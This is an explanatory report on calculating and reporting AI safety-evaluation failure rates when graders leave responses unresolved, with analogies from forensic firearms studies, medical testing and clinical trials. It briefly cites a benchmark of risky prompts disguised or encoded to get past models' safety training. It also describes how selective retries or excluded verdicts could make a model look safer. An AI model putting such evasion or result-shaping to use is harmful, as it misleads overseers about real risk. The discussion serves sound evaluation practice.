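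Neyman allocation is designed to give the most precise estimate. If a developer cares more about how high the failure rate could be, reviewers should usually label the unresolved responses first. Those responses alone can add 10 points to the rate, and 50 labels reduced that to at most 2.8 points for the fixed set. Showing that the grader has missed few failures takes many more labels. If reviewers read a random 100 of the 880 graded non-failures and find no failures, the 880 could still contain as many as 24 at 95% confidence, which would add another 2.4 points. A second grader can make this search more efficient. The second grader in the earlier example labelled 44 of the 880 as failures, so reviewers could read all 44 and a random sample of the other 836.

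Developers should also decide the number of labels before the review starts. An ordinary confidence limit isn't valid if they label in batches and stop as soon as the upper limit drops below 5%. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated a 95% interval after every item in simulated audits, the interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. They offer a wider interval that remains valid however often developers check it, but it requires a steady supply of independent items and does not cover sampling from a small fixed set such as these 100 responses.

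## How have forensic science, medical testing and clinical trials treated inconclusive results?

Forensic scientists, doctors and clinical researchers also have to calculate rates from results that are sometimes inconclusive. Forensic scientists have argued fiercely about how to count such results, because the choice affects which evidence a US court will hear. Since a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, judges deciding whether to admit scientific testimony have considered the method's known or potential error rate.

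### Three possible answers

A firearms examiner compares the marks on a bullet or cartridge case from a crime scene with the marks on test shots from a particular gun. The examiner can report an "identification" (the same gun fired both), an "elimination" (different guns fired them) or an "inconclusive" result. Most North American examiners use a scale with three grades of "inconclusive", for marks that favour a match, favour a non-match or favour neither.

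Researchers measure examiners' accuracy with black-box studies, in which they know the true source of every item and record only the examiners' answers, not their reasoning. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports one that the FBI ran with the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research center. The 173 volunteers, all US examiners, received packets by mail, each with 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases. Each set had one item of undisclosed origin and two from a single known gun. About a third of the sets were true matches. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using steel ammunition that takes marks poorly and mostly guns with consecutively made barrels.

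A false positive is an identification when different guns fired the items. The table shows the examiners' answers for the nonmatching sets and three ways to calculate an error rate from them.

| | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| False identifications | 20 | 26 |
| Inconclusive | 1,861 | 1,434 |
| Correct eliminations | 961 | 1,375 |
| Error rate if "inconclusive" counts as correct | 0.7% | 0.9% |
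| Error rate without the inconclusive answers | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Error rate if "inconclusive" counts as an error | 66% | 51% |

Monson and colleagues divide false identifications by all answers, which has the same effect as counting "inconclusive" as correct. Their main estimates are 0.66% for bullets (95% interval 0.31% to 1.42%) and 0.93% for cartridge cases (0.55% to 1.57%). These differ slightly from the simple ratios because they account for differences in error rate between examiners. Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets.

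Other reviewers have excluded inconclusive answers. A council of presidential advisers did this in 2016 with an earlier Ames study, in a table reproduced in *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025). The exclusion raised the false positive rate from 1.0% over all answers to 1.5%.

The convention has also changed. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) reports that a company that tests examiners' proficiency counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998. The company seems to have stopped partly because error rates in ballistics were high. A developer that decided to count unresolved responses as safe after seeing a 12.0% failure rate would be doing much the same.

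The 66% in the table is the share of nonmatching sets that examiners did not eliminate. It is not a possible value of the false positive rate, because an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not made a false identification. The 12.0% in the invented evaluation, by contrast, is a possible value of the failure rate, because an unresolved response may really be a failure. The range from 0.7% to 66% would make sense as bounds on how often examiners would have been wrong if forced to choose. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, note that US guidance on diagnostic tests effectively bounds error rates in the same way.

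### When "inconclusive" is the right answer

Firearms examiners have good reason to be allowed to answer "inconclusive". A bullet may hit a wall, corrode or pick up few marks, and Monson and colleagues argue that "inconclusive" is then the proper conclusion. Forcing a choice would produce more false identifications, which can help to convict innocent people. *Blind testing in firearms* compares an inconclusive result to a toxicology result below the instrument's detection limit. It also warns that an inconclusive answer can be a sign of error if the test's designers expected a definite one.

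Examiners in the FBI/Ames test had extra reasons for caution. They did not have the gun or know how many shots separated the items. About 7% worked under laboratory policies against eliminating a gun based on fine marks alone.

Some inconclusive answers had little to do with what the examiner could see. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, quote a participant who hesitated to eliminate items despite being "very confident they were not fired in the same firearm", a view that the recorded answer did not show.

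In this test, an inconclusive answer was also evidence that the bullets came from different guns, because examiners gave it for 65% of nonmatching bullet sets but only 20% of matching ones. Luby and Kadane cite a report that prosecutors may use such answers as evidence of guilt, although these figures suggest the opposite.

Critics object that an examiner can avoid errors by rarely committing to an answer. *A call for open science in forensics* points out that examiners set their own thresholds for "inconclusive", which directly affect their measured accuracy. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, give the extreme case of a method that always returns "inconclusive" and so has a 0% error rate, but is useless.

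Swofford and colleagues conclude that inconclusive answers are neither correct nor incorrect, because an examiner who gives one makes no claim about the source. They recommend publishing the share of each answer (match, nonmatch and inconclusive) separately for matching and nonmatching items. Any pair of error rates leaves out some of the information in those six figures. In one of their examples, two methods both have error rates of 1%, but an inconclusive answer suggests a match under one method and a nonmatch under the other.

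Some forensic researchers distinguish between whether an examiner followed the method's rules and whether the answer was false. An examiner who ignores clear marks and answers "inconclusive" has applied the method badly, even though the answer is not false. The same distinction is useful for a grader that may abstain. If its instructions reserve "not assessable" for truncated responses, an evaluator can check whether the grader used the label only for those.

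Luby and Kadane try to work out how many inconclusive answers are due to the examiners and how many to the items. If two of eight examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the others never do, the examiners are the cause. If all eight give that answer for one item and for no others, the item is the cause. Luby and Kadane calculate each examiner's share of inconclusive answers and each item's share, then compare how much the two vary:

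share due to examiners = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

In a fingerprint study, this method attributed only 6.5% of the inconclusive answers on matching prints to the examiners. For nonmatching bullets in the FBI/Ames study, it attributed 74% to them, or 87% after adjusting for the different items each examiner saw. These figures exclude examiners who never eliminated a gun based on fine marks. If that 87% of inconclusive answers counts as failures, examiners failed on about 51% of the nonmatching bullets.

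The method is unreliable when answers hardly vary. Examiners who never eliminated a gun based on fine marks answered "inconclusive" for almost every nonmatching bullet, and the two versions of the calculation gave 25% and 99.5% as the examiners' share. Examiners may also agree because they share a habit, so their agreement doesn't show that an item was impossible to judge.

Safety evaluators can borrow the basic idea by running several graders on the same responses. In JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the passage comparisons while 23 other graders refused none, which shows that the items could be graded. If every grader had refused the same items, the evaluator would have had more reason to examine them.

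### Answers that never came back

Khan and Carriquiry accept the original study's treatment of inconclusive answers and examine a separate problem, the comparisons that examiners left blank, which survey researchers call item non-response. They estimate the non-response rate across the whole study at 35.6% for bullets and 35.1% for cartridge cases.

Khan and Carriquiry assume that each of the 173 examiners received six packets with 15 bullet comparisons each, for a total of 15,570, and that examiners returned 10,020. Chumbley and colleagues describe the later packets as less of an obligation, because the organizers asked examiners to complete as many as their workload allowed, up to six. The published error rates come only from the first round of the study, where Khan and Carriquiry put non-response at about 17.9% for nonmatching bullets.

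Blanks would make the error rate look too low if examiners tended to skip comparisons they would have got wrong. Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs of this in a study of palm prints, because its data were more complete. Examiners outside the United States were 18% of that study's participants but made half of its false positives. They were also 29% of the examiners who left more than half of their items blank, compared with 19% of all examiners in this analysis. A difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other groups with higher error rates did not. This is weak evidence that blanks are related to errors, and it may not apply to firearms.

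Khan and Carriquiry then used a simulation to show how many errors could go uncounted when blanks were informative. Each of 173 simulated examiners was given 20 nonmatching bullet sets. Ten examiners would make a false identification on 55% to 60% of sets, and the other 163 on at most 0.7%. The simulation varied the chance that an examiner would leave a set blank when their answer would have been wrong, while keeping total non-response at about 17.9%.

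When that chance was 87%, the simulated answers closely matched the published results. The false positive rate was 0.7%, and 163 examiners had no false positives. But the rate over all the simulated sets, including the blanks, was 3.6%, about five times as high.

The 3.6% is an illustration, and Khan and Carriquiry say it does not estimate the study's true error rate. About 3.3 percentage points of it come from the error rates they chose for the ten careless examiners. Data released later also did not fit the simulation. Nearly every examiner had returned either all of the first-round comparisons or exactly half, and all the false positives came from examiners who had returned everything.

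We can calculate how high the false identification rate could be without a simulation. Under Khan and Carriquiry's assumptions, examiners should have judged 3,460 nonmatching bullet sets, and 618 of these have no usable answer. The rate is 0.6% if none of the 618 would have been a false identification, and 18.4% if all of them would have been. The upper figure is implausible because even the worst examiner misidentified only 4 of 18 nonmatching sets. Applying that examiner's rate to all 618 gives an overall rate of about 4.5%. The published data don't show that the true rate is below 1%.

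### Medical tests that give no reading

Medical researchers usually judge a test by comparing its results with those of a more reliable one, called the reference test. The standard table for this comparison has only positive and negative rows and columns, so it has no place for a blurred scan or a borderline blood result. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, warn that leaving such results out can mislead readers about how accurate and useful a test is.

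*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* proposes reporting inconclusive results according to their cause. Valid inconclusive results, such as a borderline reading from a test that worked properly, go in the main table, which then has six cells instead of four. Invalid results and missing values go in a separate table. Both tables show how many of the patients had the disease according to the reference test.

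STARD 2015, a checklist for reporting studies of test accuracy, has a separate item for indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's guidance, *15. Indeterminate results*, cites Shinkins and colleagues. Reporting can still be poor when a checklist exists, and *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* found that 76% of the studies it reviewed did not adequately report how they handled missing data.

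A trial of landiolol, a drug that slows the heart, shows how much the choice of patients can matter. In *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, phase II dose-finding study*, patients received the drug or a placebo before a CT scan of the heart's arteries. The table compares the placebo group with the higher-dose group.

| | Placebo | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 58 | 53 |
| Patients with readable scans | 34 | 41 |
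| Correct diagnoses | 29 | 39 |
| Correct among readable scans | 85% | 95% |
| Correct among all patients | 50% | 74% |

Among readable scans, the drug seems to improve accuracy by 10 percentage points. Among all patients, the improvement is 24 points, because the drug also made more scans readable. The larger figure is more useful to a doctor, who has to order another test whenever a scan can't be read.

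Some researchers go further and count every inconclusive result as a mistake. Under this "intention to diagnose" rule, described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, an unreadable scan counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. This avoids overstating a test's accuracy. But it can't give a safety failure rate, because it requires the evaluator to already know which unresolved responses are failures.

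Counting unreadable results as positive is another cautious choice, but it can be very inaccurate. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, 78 of 285 arteries were unreadable. Including them lowered overall accuracy from 87% to 66% and the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%. These figures imply that the researchers counted all 78 as diseased, although only about 8 were. Disease was, if anything, less common in the unreadable arteries than in the readable ones.

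Safety evaluators can fill in the six cells once people have reviewed some of the unresolved responses. In the invented evaluation, reviewers checked a random half of the 100 unresolved responses, and their findings suggest that 20 of the 100 are failures. If all 900 of the grader's verdicts are correct, the table is as follows.

| True label | Graded as failure | Graded as non-failure | Unresolved |
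|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Non-failure | 0 | 880 | 80 |

The grader leaves half of the failures unresolved but only about 8% of the non-failures, so a failure is about six times as likely to go unresolved. Similarly, inconclusive answers were three times as common for nonmatching bullets as for matching ones. A developer that published only the grader's accuracy on resolved responses, which is 100% here, would hide this difference.

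### Dropouts in clinical trials

When patients drop out of a clinical trial, researchers can use worst-case imputation, which assumes that everyone missing from the treatment group did badly and everyone missing from the control group did well. Reversing both assumptions gives the best case. The earlier comparison between the developer's model and its rival used the same calculation.

Extreme assumptions about missing outcomes can greatly change a trial's apparent result. In the internet smoking trial discussed earlier, more than half of the participants had no recorded outcome. The overall quit rate is 9% if all of them were still smoking and 68% if all of them had quit. The researchers' estimate for the missing participants puts the overall rate at about 17% to 20%, roughly twice the rate obtained by assuming they were all still smoking.

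Comparisons between groups can also change direction, as one did in the earlier study of group support for smokers. If a result holds under the worst-case assumption about the dropouts, its supporters don't need to argue further about them. Otherwise, they have to explain why that assumption is unrealistic, though the result may still be right.

Smoking researchers often count every missing participant in every group as a smoker. This gives a cautious estimate of the quit rate, but not necessarily of the treatment's effect, because it penalizes whichever group has more dropouts. The same problem can arise when comparing two language models. Counting every unresolved response as a failure gives the developer's model a failure rate of 12.0% and its rival 6.0%. If the rival had more unresolved responses, a developer could use this apparently strict rule to make its own model look better by comparison.

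### Why a blocked grading call is different

When a forensic examiner reports an inconclusive result, the reason can be the condition of the bullet itself. The closest equivalent in a safety evaluation is a grader that reads the whole response and returns "not assessable", or a human reviewer who can't decide. In either case, the response may be ambiguous, although graders also abstain for less valid reasons.

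A blocked grading call gives no finding about the response. The prompt, the response or the grading instructions may have triggered the provider's filter, and often nobody outside the company can tell which. In the Brazilian-Portuguese evaluation, the refusals depended on the prompt, not the response. A block isn't evidence that a response is ambiguous or suspicious. Evaluators also can't justify counting a blocked response as safe by arguing, as firearms researchers can about examiners, that declining to answer isn't a mistake.

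A forensic black-box study tests the examiner who gives the inconclusive answer, so it is reasonable to ask whether that answer should count against the examiner. In a safety evaluation, however, a missing verdict reflects on the grader, not the model being tested.

Evaluators can also send a blocked response to another grader or a person, because its full text still exists, whereas a firearms examiner can't restore marks that a damaged bullet has lost. Shinkins and colleagues distinguish valid inconclusive results from invalid ones, which helps show how many missing verdicts the evaluator could probably recover. If 15 of the invented evaluation's 100 unresolved responses were abstentions and 85 were blocked calls, the evaluator should list them separately and send the 85 elsewhere for grading. All 100 still belong in the denominator until new verdicts arrive.

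## What do AI evaluations report now, and what should a full report contain?

AI evaluators usually leave unresolved items out of the rates they publish, sometimes only because their software does so by default. A reader can still calculate the no-assumption range if the evaluators also publish an accurate count of those items.

### What Inspect does by default

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, handles each test item in one of three ways. If the scorer (the code that assigns scores) produces a verdict, the item counts towards the result. If scoring fails, for example because of a server failure, Inspect records an error. If the scorer runs normally but can't find a grade in the grader's reply, Inspect marks the item as unscored.

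| Item | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Scoring error | None | No |
| 4 | Unreadable verdict from the grader | None | No |

Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, or 50%. Two of the four items have no verdict, so the true figure could be from 25% to 75%. The summary counts two scored items and one unscored item. It leaves out the fourth, which had an error, because Inspect records the error only with the individual item. Anyone who calculates the unresolved share from the summary therefore gets a third instead of a half. By default, a run stops at its first error, so this omission can occur only if the evaluator has told Inspect to continue.

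Running each prompt more than once can hide missing verdicts completely, because Inspect averages the runs of each prompt before it counts unscored items. If one run of a prompt is correct and the other is unscored, the average is 1, and the summary shows one scored item and no unscored ones. Suppose the 1,000 responses in the invented evaluation came from 500 prompts, each run twice, and the 100 unresolved responses belonged to 100 different prompts. The summary would show 500 scored items and none unscored.

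The averaging also replaces each missing verdict with the result of the prompt's other run, which amounts to assuming that verdicts are missing at random within each prompt. Inspect keeps every run's original results in its log, so evaluators can count the missing verdicts before averaging.

Evaluators who write their own scorers can also lose verdicts, judging by AISI's *Custom Scorers*. A scorer may return nothing for items outside its scope, such as an essay question in a test of computer code. Inspect then creates no score and doesn't add the item to the unscored count. If the scorer also returns nothing when a grader fails, the summary won't show that a verdict is missing.

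The other risk is that Inspect, when converting text labels to numbers, turns any label it doesn't recognise into zero by default. If a grader can answer "inconclusive" but nobody has defined that label, the inconclusive items count as failures when 1 means "safe" and as non-failures when 1 means "failure".

Retries need just as much care. Inspect's built-in graders ask for each grade once and don't ask again if the reply is unreadable, but they save the full reply, so evaluators can try to repair it later. After an error, however, an optional setting can rerun the whole item, including the evaluated model's response.

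Replacing a response that the grader failed to score could bias the failure rate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time on each of ten prompts, and the grader's provider returns an error for every harmful answer. Each rerun may produce a harmless answer, which the grader can score. With enough reruns, all ten prompts would be scored as "non-failure". The report would show a failure rate of zero and no unresolved items, although the true rate is 50%.

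### Leaving verdicts out can change the ranking

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes leaving out unreadable verdicts as standard practice and does so in its main results. DrugAudit is a set of 3,772 questions about medicines. DrugClaw is a system that looks up the answers in drug databases, using either a simple "linear" mode or a more elaborate "graph" mode. A grader model compares each answer with a reference and replies "Yes", "Partial" or "No". These replies determine 40% of an overall index, and citation quality determines the rest.

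The grader Llama-3.1-70B gave no readable verdict on 47% of answers from the graph mode and 30% from the linear mode. With a second grader, the shares were 50% and 35%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the graph mode's answers, which combine several claims and are harder to grade. They also recalculated the index with every unreadable verdict counted as "No". The table gives the original and recalculated values for the Llama grader, and the last column adds a version that counts every unreadable verdict as "Yes".

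| System | Left out | Counted as "No" | Counted as "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.632 | 0.504 | 0.692 |
| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.626 | 0.548 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5 without tools | 0.513 | 0.513 | At most 0.516 |

DrugClaw's graph mode ranks first when unreadable verdicts are left out, but its linear mode ranks first when they count as "No". Wang and colleagues point this out and stress that one of DrugClaw's modes leads either way. They don't mention that the graph mode falls slightly below GPT-5 alone with both graders when unreadable verdicts count as "No".

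The linear mode's lead over GPT-5 is much more secure. Even if every unreadable verdict on the linear mode's answers should have been "No", it would score 0.548, above GPT-5's highest possible score. The two DrugClaw modes have overlapping ranges, so these verdicts can't show which is better. Most systems in the study had few unreadable verdicts, but the top-ranked one had no readable verdict for about half of its answers, which the main table does not show.

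Measures of agreement between graders can have the same gap. Wang and colleagues report a very high kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of 0.88 between their two graders. But it covers only the 22,471 of 26,404 answers for which both graders gave a readable verdict. In the graph mode, both did so for 1,871 of 3,772 answers.

### Reading disputed cases both ways

Some evaluators leave out disputed items as well as unreadable ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, collected 37,660 responses from four language models to risky Chinese prompts, many disguised to get past safety training. They labelled each response as safe, unsafe or disputed, using other models and expert checks of selected samples. They calculated the unsafe rate by dividing the number of unsafe responses by the total number of safe and unsafe ones, leaving out 465 disputed responses.

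These are only 1.2% of the total, but they are concentrated in prompts that ask the model to decode a hidden request and prompts that ask it to write its answer in code. The rates and ranges below are calculated from the published counts.

| Prompts | Safe | Unsafe | Disputed | Rate without disputed | Range if disputed could be either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded request | 607 | 319 | 150 | 34.4% | 29.6% to 43.6% |
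| Encoded answer | 1,750 | 187 | 215 | 9.7% | 8.7% to 18.7% |
| All prompts | 30,116 | 7,079 | 465 | 19.0% | 18.8% to 20.0% |

The disputed responses would barely change the unsafe rate for the whole benchmark, but they could almost double it for encoded answers. Readers couldn't tell this from the overall unresolved share, which is a good reason to publish that share by category.

Yang and colleagues handle disputes differently when they test automated graders. One of the seven graders, Qwen3Guard, can answer "disputed", and they report its accuracy under two rules. If "disputed" counts as safe, the grader detects 45.4% of unsafe responses and raises false alarms on 6.8% of safe ones. If it counts as unsafe, the figures rise to 60.2% and 14.9%. A developer could use either pair of figures, as long as it applied the same rule to "disputed" answers in its own test.

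Yang and colleagues also publish the number of usable outputs for each grader. NeMo Guard, for instance, produced 625 outputs that they couldn't convert to a label. They recommend that studies of graders report both this coverage and the rule for disputed outputs. They report only one version of the unsafe rate for each of the four models, but readers can calculate the others from the counts.

### Publishing the unresolved share

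A language model, like a firearms examiner, can appear to make fewer mistakes just because it decides fewer cases. *Beyond QASecClaw* (Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen, 2026) guards against this by reporting the share of unresolved cases beside the error rates. The study asked language models to decide whether code contained a real vulnerability, using one, five or ten separate assessments per case. A case stayed unresolved if no decision got a majority.

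The test had 160 cases, of which 100 were real vulnerabilities, and the researchers ran it twice. A single assessment wrongly dismissed 33 and 36 real vulnerabilities in the two runs. The version with ten assessments wrongly dismissed 31 and 28, so it looked safer, but it left 111 and 113 cases unresolved, compared with 72 and 74 for a single assessment. The researchers had not submitted 64 of those unresolved cases to the ten-assessment version.

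Al Mamun and colleagues kept the 64 cases in the denominator and listed them separately from cases on which the models reached no decision. They conclude that the lower count is not evidence that more assessments help, though it would have looked like an improvement if they had not reported the unresolved share.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, want evaluators to publish the number of items at every stage and the rule that removed items between stages. For a safety evaluation, these numbers would cover prompts planned, responses obtained, responses sent to the grader and verdicts returned. Zhu and Chang tested a method for detecting faults in a simulated decision system whose own behaviour determined how much data each component produced. Of 72 combinations of component and operating condition, 17 had too little data at a first check and one more failed a second check.

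They also recommend reporting abstentions separately for groups that matter in real use, because abstentions may be concentrated in rare cases that don't show up in an overall figure. Their own safety result shows why the scope of a claim matters. They found no false detections in 20 components, which gives an upper 95% limit of 13.9%, but the result covers only the 20 of the system's 24 components that had enough data.

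Zhu and Chang propose replacing a single "pass" or "fail" verdict with a list of separate findings, each with its own limits. Their simulation shows that evaluators can keep such a list, but they didn't test whether readers make better decisions with one.

### What official guidance covers

Official bodies have started to standardise automated evaluations, but mostly those that measure what a model can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, where a rule on missing verdicts would fit naturally. According to the draft's introduction, as quoted in a comment from Princeton University, the guide "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities". The introduction adds that many of the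 practices also apply to other model properties, such as robustness.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Its next draft in this area, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, or how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU and Japan. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as safety failure rates usually do. It also excludes the interpretation of results and tests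 of safeguards. It therefore gives no rule for calculating a failure rate when some responses are unresolved.

Some of its advice is still useful. It recommends comparing a grader's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample, keeping the grader's full logs, and reporting uncertainty with measures such as confidence intervals. That sample should include unresolved responses. A random 100 responses from the invented evaluation would include about ten without a verdict, and an evaluator who discarded those would be checking the grader only on responses it had resolved.

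The document also describes preregistration as best practice and lists draft reports of results among the things to prepare before testing. A developer that preregistered a draft with a blank cell for the unresolved share would commit to publishing that figure even if it turned out to be embarrassing.

### A report for the invented evaluation

The table below is a full report for the invented evaluation, using results from earlier sections.

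| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Items that should have a verdict | 1,000 responses, one per prompt |
| Verdicts | 20 failures, 880 non-failures |
| Unresolved items | 100 (10.0%): 85 blocked calls, 15 abstentions |
| Unresolved share by category | High-risk prompts 40.0% (80 of 200); others 2.5% (20 of 800) |
| Unresolved share by model | Developer's model 10.0%; rival 2.0% |
| Retry rule | One repeat of each failed call, on the same response, before human review |
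| No-assumption range | 2.0% to 12.0%; with sampling error, 1.3% to 13.8% |
| Human review | Random 50 of the 100 unresolved: 10 failures, 40 non-failures |
| Main estimate | 4.0% |
| Assumptions behind it | Correct verdicts and human labels; random choice of the 50 |
| Upper 95% limit | 4.8% for these responses; 5.3% for similar prompts |
| Tipping point for a 5% rate | 30 failures among the 100 unresolved |
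| Grader checks | Caught 16 of 20 known failures; no false alarms on 300 known non-failures |
| Estimate allowing for grader errors | 3.1% to 5.3%, before sampling error in the human review |

The first three entries matter most because a reader can calculate the no-assumption range and the resolved-only rate from them. If possible, the report should also count the missing verdicts by cause. For example, 72 of the 80 unresolved high-risk responses might be unresolved because of blocked calls and the other 8 because of abstentions. Critics could then check whether the grader was blocking the responses most likely to be harmful.

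A developer that compares its model with others should publish all of these entries for every model, because the share of unresolved items may differ between models as much as it does here.

The report should state its assumptions beside the main estimate because a different method would give a different number. Without human review, the developer might have assumed that verdicts were missing at random within each risk category, which would give 3.0%. The report can also include the resolved-only rate of 2.2% for comparison with older reports, but not as the main result.

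Human review also changes the tipping point. With 20 graded failures and 10 more found by reviewers, the model would reach a 5% failure rate if 20 of the 50 unread responses were failures. That is 40% of the unread responses, twice the failure rate in the random half that people read. A reader who distrusts the random selection can still use the labels to limit the overall failure rate to between 3.0% and 8.0%.

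The retry entry should give the number of items affected. Suppose 160 responses had no verdict after the first attempt and repeating the failed calls resolved 60 of them. If the report mentions only the 100 left unresolved, readers can't check whether the other 60 verdicts came from regrading the original responses or from grading new ones. Evaluators should also report whether they retried only some kinds of response. If a developer reran the grader only on responses already marked as failures, the reported failure rate could fall but could not rise.

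If nobody reviewed the unresolved responses, the report should say so and give either the range or an estimate with a stated assumption as its main result. The report should also say which entries the developer set before seeing the counts, especially the prompt categories, the assumption and the number of human labels.

### Length and the case for one number

The full table has 14 rows, and a developer may run dozens of evaluations before a release. Few people would read a report that printed the table for every evaluation, and those who did could miss an alarming result among routine ones. Most of the table can go in an appendix or a data file. Yang and colleagues released their 37,660 records with each grader's original output, the converted label and whether the conversion had worked. Inspect's logs already contain much of the same information, so a program can fill in the counts. Only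 the human review entry requires much extra work.

The report can also be shorter when missing verdicts can't affect the conclusion. If the grader had left two of 1,000 responses unresolved and found 20 failures, the range would be 2.0% to 2.2%. The three counts and the range would be enough, because no assumption about the two responses could bring the rate near 5%. How many missing verdicts matter depends on how close the result is to the threshold, so a fixed rule such as "ignore missing verdicts if they are below 1% of the total" would be unsafe.

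There is a good case for a single headline number. People who compare many models need something they can sort, and a customer or minister may read only one line. AILuminate's five grades are meant for such readers. If a developer publishes only a range, journalists and competitors will quote whichever end suits them.

Reporting a range can also put an honest developer at a disadvantage. Suppose the developer reports "2.0% to 12.0%" while a competitor with the same results leaves out its unresolved responses and reports "2.2%". The competitor's model will look safer. One developer can't solve this alone. A common format would help, and bodies such as NIST or the international network could create one by requiring the three counts wherever a failure rate appears.

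The headline can then give one number and disclose the missing verdicts in a single line: "Estimated failure rate 4.0%; the automated grader gave no verdict on 10% of responses, and people reviewed half of those." Without any human review, the headline should be the range, "2.0% to 12.0%", unless the developer states an assumption about the missing verdicts in the same line. A grading scheme could similarly print two grades when the range covers both.

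## How should a release threshold be applied to a range?

The developer's rule forbids release if the failure rate is above 5%, but the rate in the invented evaluation could be anywhere from 2.0% to 12.0%. The rule doesn't cover a range that extends to both sides of the threshold, so the developer needs a second rule, preferably one written before the test.

### Three outcomes

The simplest such rule compares the whole range with the threshold.

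- The model passes if the whole range is at or below the threshold.
- The model fails if the whole range is above it.
- Otherwise the result is undecided, and the developer takes a next step that it named in advance.

The table applies the rule to several possible results from a test of 1,000 responses.

| Graded failures | Unresolved | Possible failure rates | Outcome at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2.0% to 4.0% | Pass |
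| 20 | 100 | 2.0% to 12.0% | Undecided |
| 40 | 20 | 4.0% to 6.0% | Undecided |
| 60 | 20 | 6.0% to 8.0% | Fail |

The second row shows the developer's model and the third shows the rival model. Neither developer can claim that its model passes, though the rival model has far fewer missing verdicts.

An undecided model should stay unreleased until the next step is complete. If an undecided result allowed release, a developer could avoid failing by leaving enough responses ungraded. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a system that consultants use to check AI tools that answer questions from a company's documents. The system's four outcomes are "promote", "manual review", "block" and "not evaluable". A missing measurement or an unreadable grade can lead to "manual review" or "not evaluable", but never to "promote".

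"Undecided" and "fail" both delay release, but they call for different work. A model that fails needs more safety training or stronger filters around it. An undecided model may already meet the threshold, but more evidence is needed to tell. The next step should therefore be to get more verdicts by repairing unreadable replies, repeating failed calls, and then having people label a random sample of whatever remains.

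The rule also has to state which failure rate it applies to. After people reviewed 50 of the unresolved responses, the upper limit was 4.8% for the 1,000 responses tested and 5.3% for similar prompts. The model passes if the rule applies to the tested responses, but the result is still undecided for similar prompts. The rate for similar prompts is usually the right one to use because users will send new prompts. The developer's next step would therefore be a larger test with the same kind of review.

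### The largest unresolved share that allows a pass

The top of the no-assumption range is the share of graded failures plus the unresolved share. For a pass, that sum can't exceed the threshold, so

largest unresolved share = threshold − graded failures / all responses

In the invented evaluation, the largest share of unresolved responses that could pass is 5% − 2%, or 3%. The developer could therefore pass with up to 30 unresolved responses, but has 100. This allowance shrinks as the graded failure rate rises, from 5% of responses for a model with no graded failures to 1% for a model with 4% graded failures.

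These figures leave out sampling error. In a test of 1,000 responses, graded failures and unresolved responses together can't exceed 38 if the exact one-sided 95% upper limit is to stay at or below 5%. With 20 graded failures, up to 18 responses (1.8%) can be unresolved. In a test of 10,000 with also 2% graded failures, about 2.6% can be unresolved.

Only a verdict of "non-failure" lowers the top of the range, so the developer needs 70 of them to get from 100 unresolved responses down to the allowance. If 20 of the 100 are failures, reviewers reading in random order would have to label about 87 responses, on average, to find 70 non-failures. By using a confidence limit from a random sample, the developer could reach a conclusion about the same 1,000 responses with 50 labels, but with a 5% risk of error.

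### Guard bands

Engineers have long had to decide whether a part meets a specification when the measurement is uncertain. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band.

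Under "guarded acceptance", the acceptance limit is stricter than the tolerance limit by a guard band, often twice the standard uncertainty. With a guard band of that size and normally distributed measurement errors, an item measured exactly at the acceptance limit has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the specification. Without a guard band, the two limits are the same, and an item measured exactly there has about a 50% chance.

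A guard band is a margin subtracted from the threshold. To account for missing verdicts, it must be as wide as the unresolved share. With a 5% threshold and 2% of items unresolved, the developer could accept up to 3% graded failures. With 10% unresolved, the guard band is wider than the threshold, so even a test with no graded failures would not pass.

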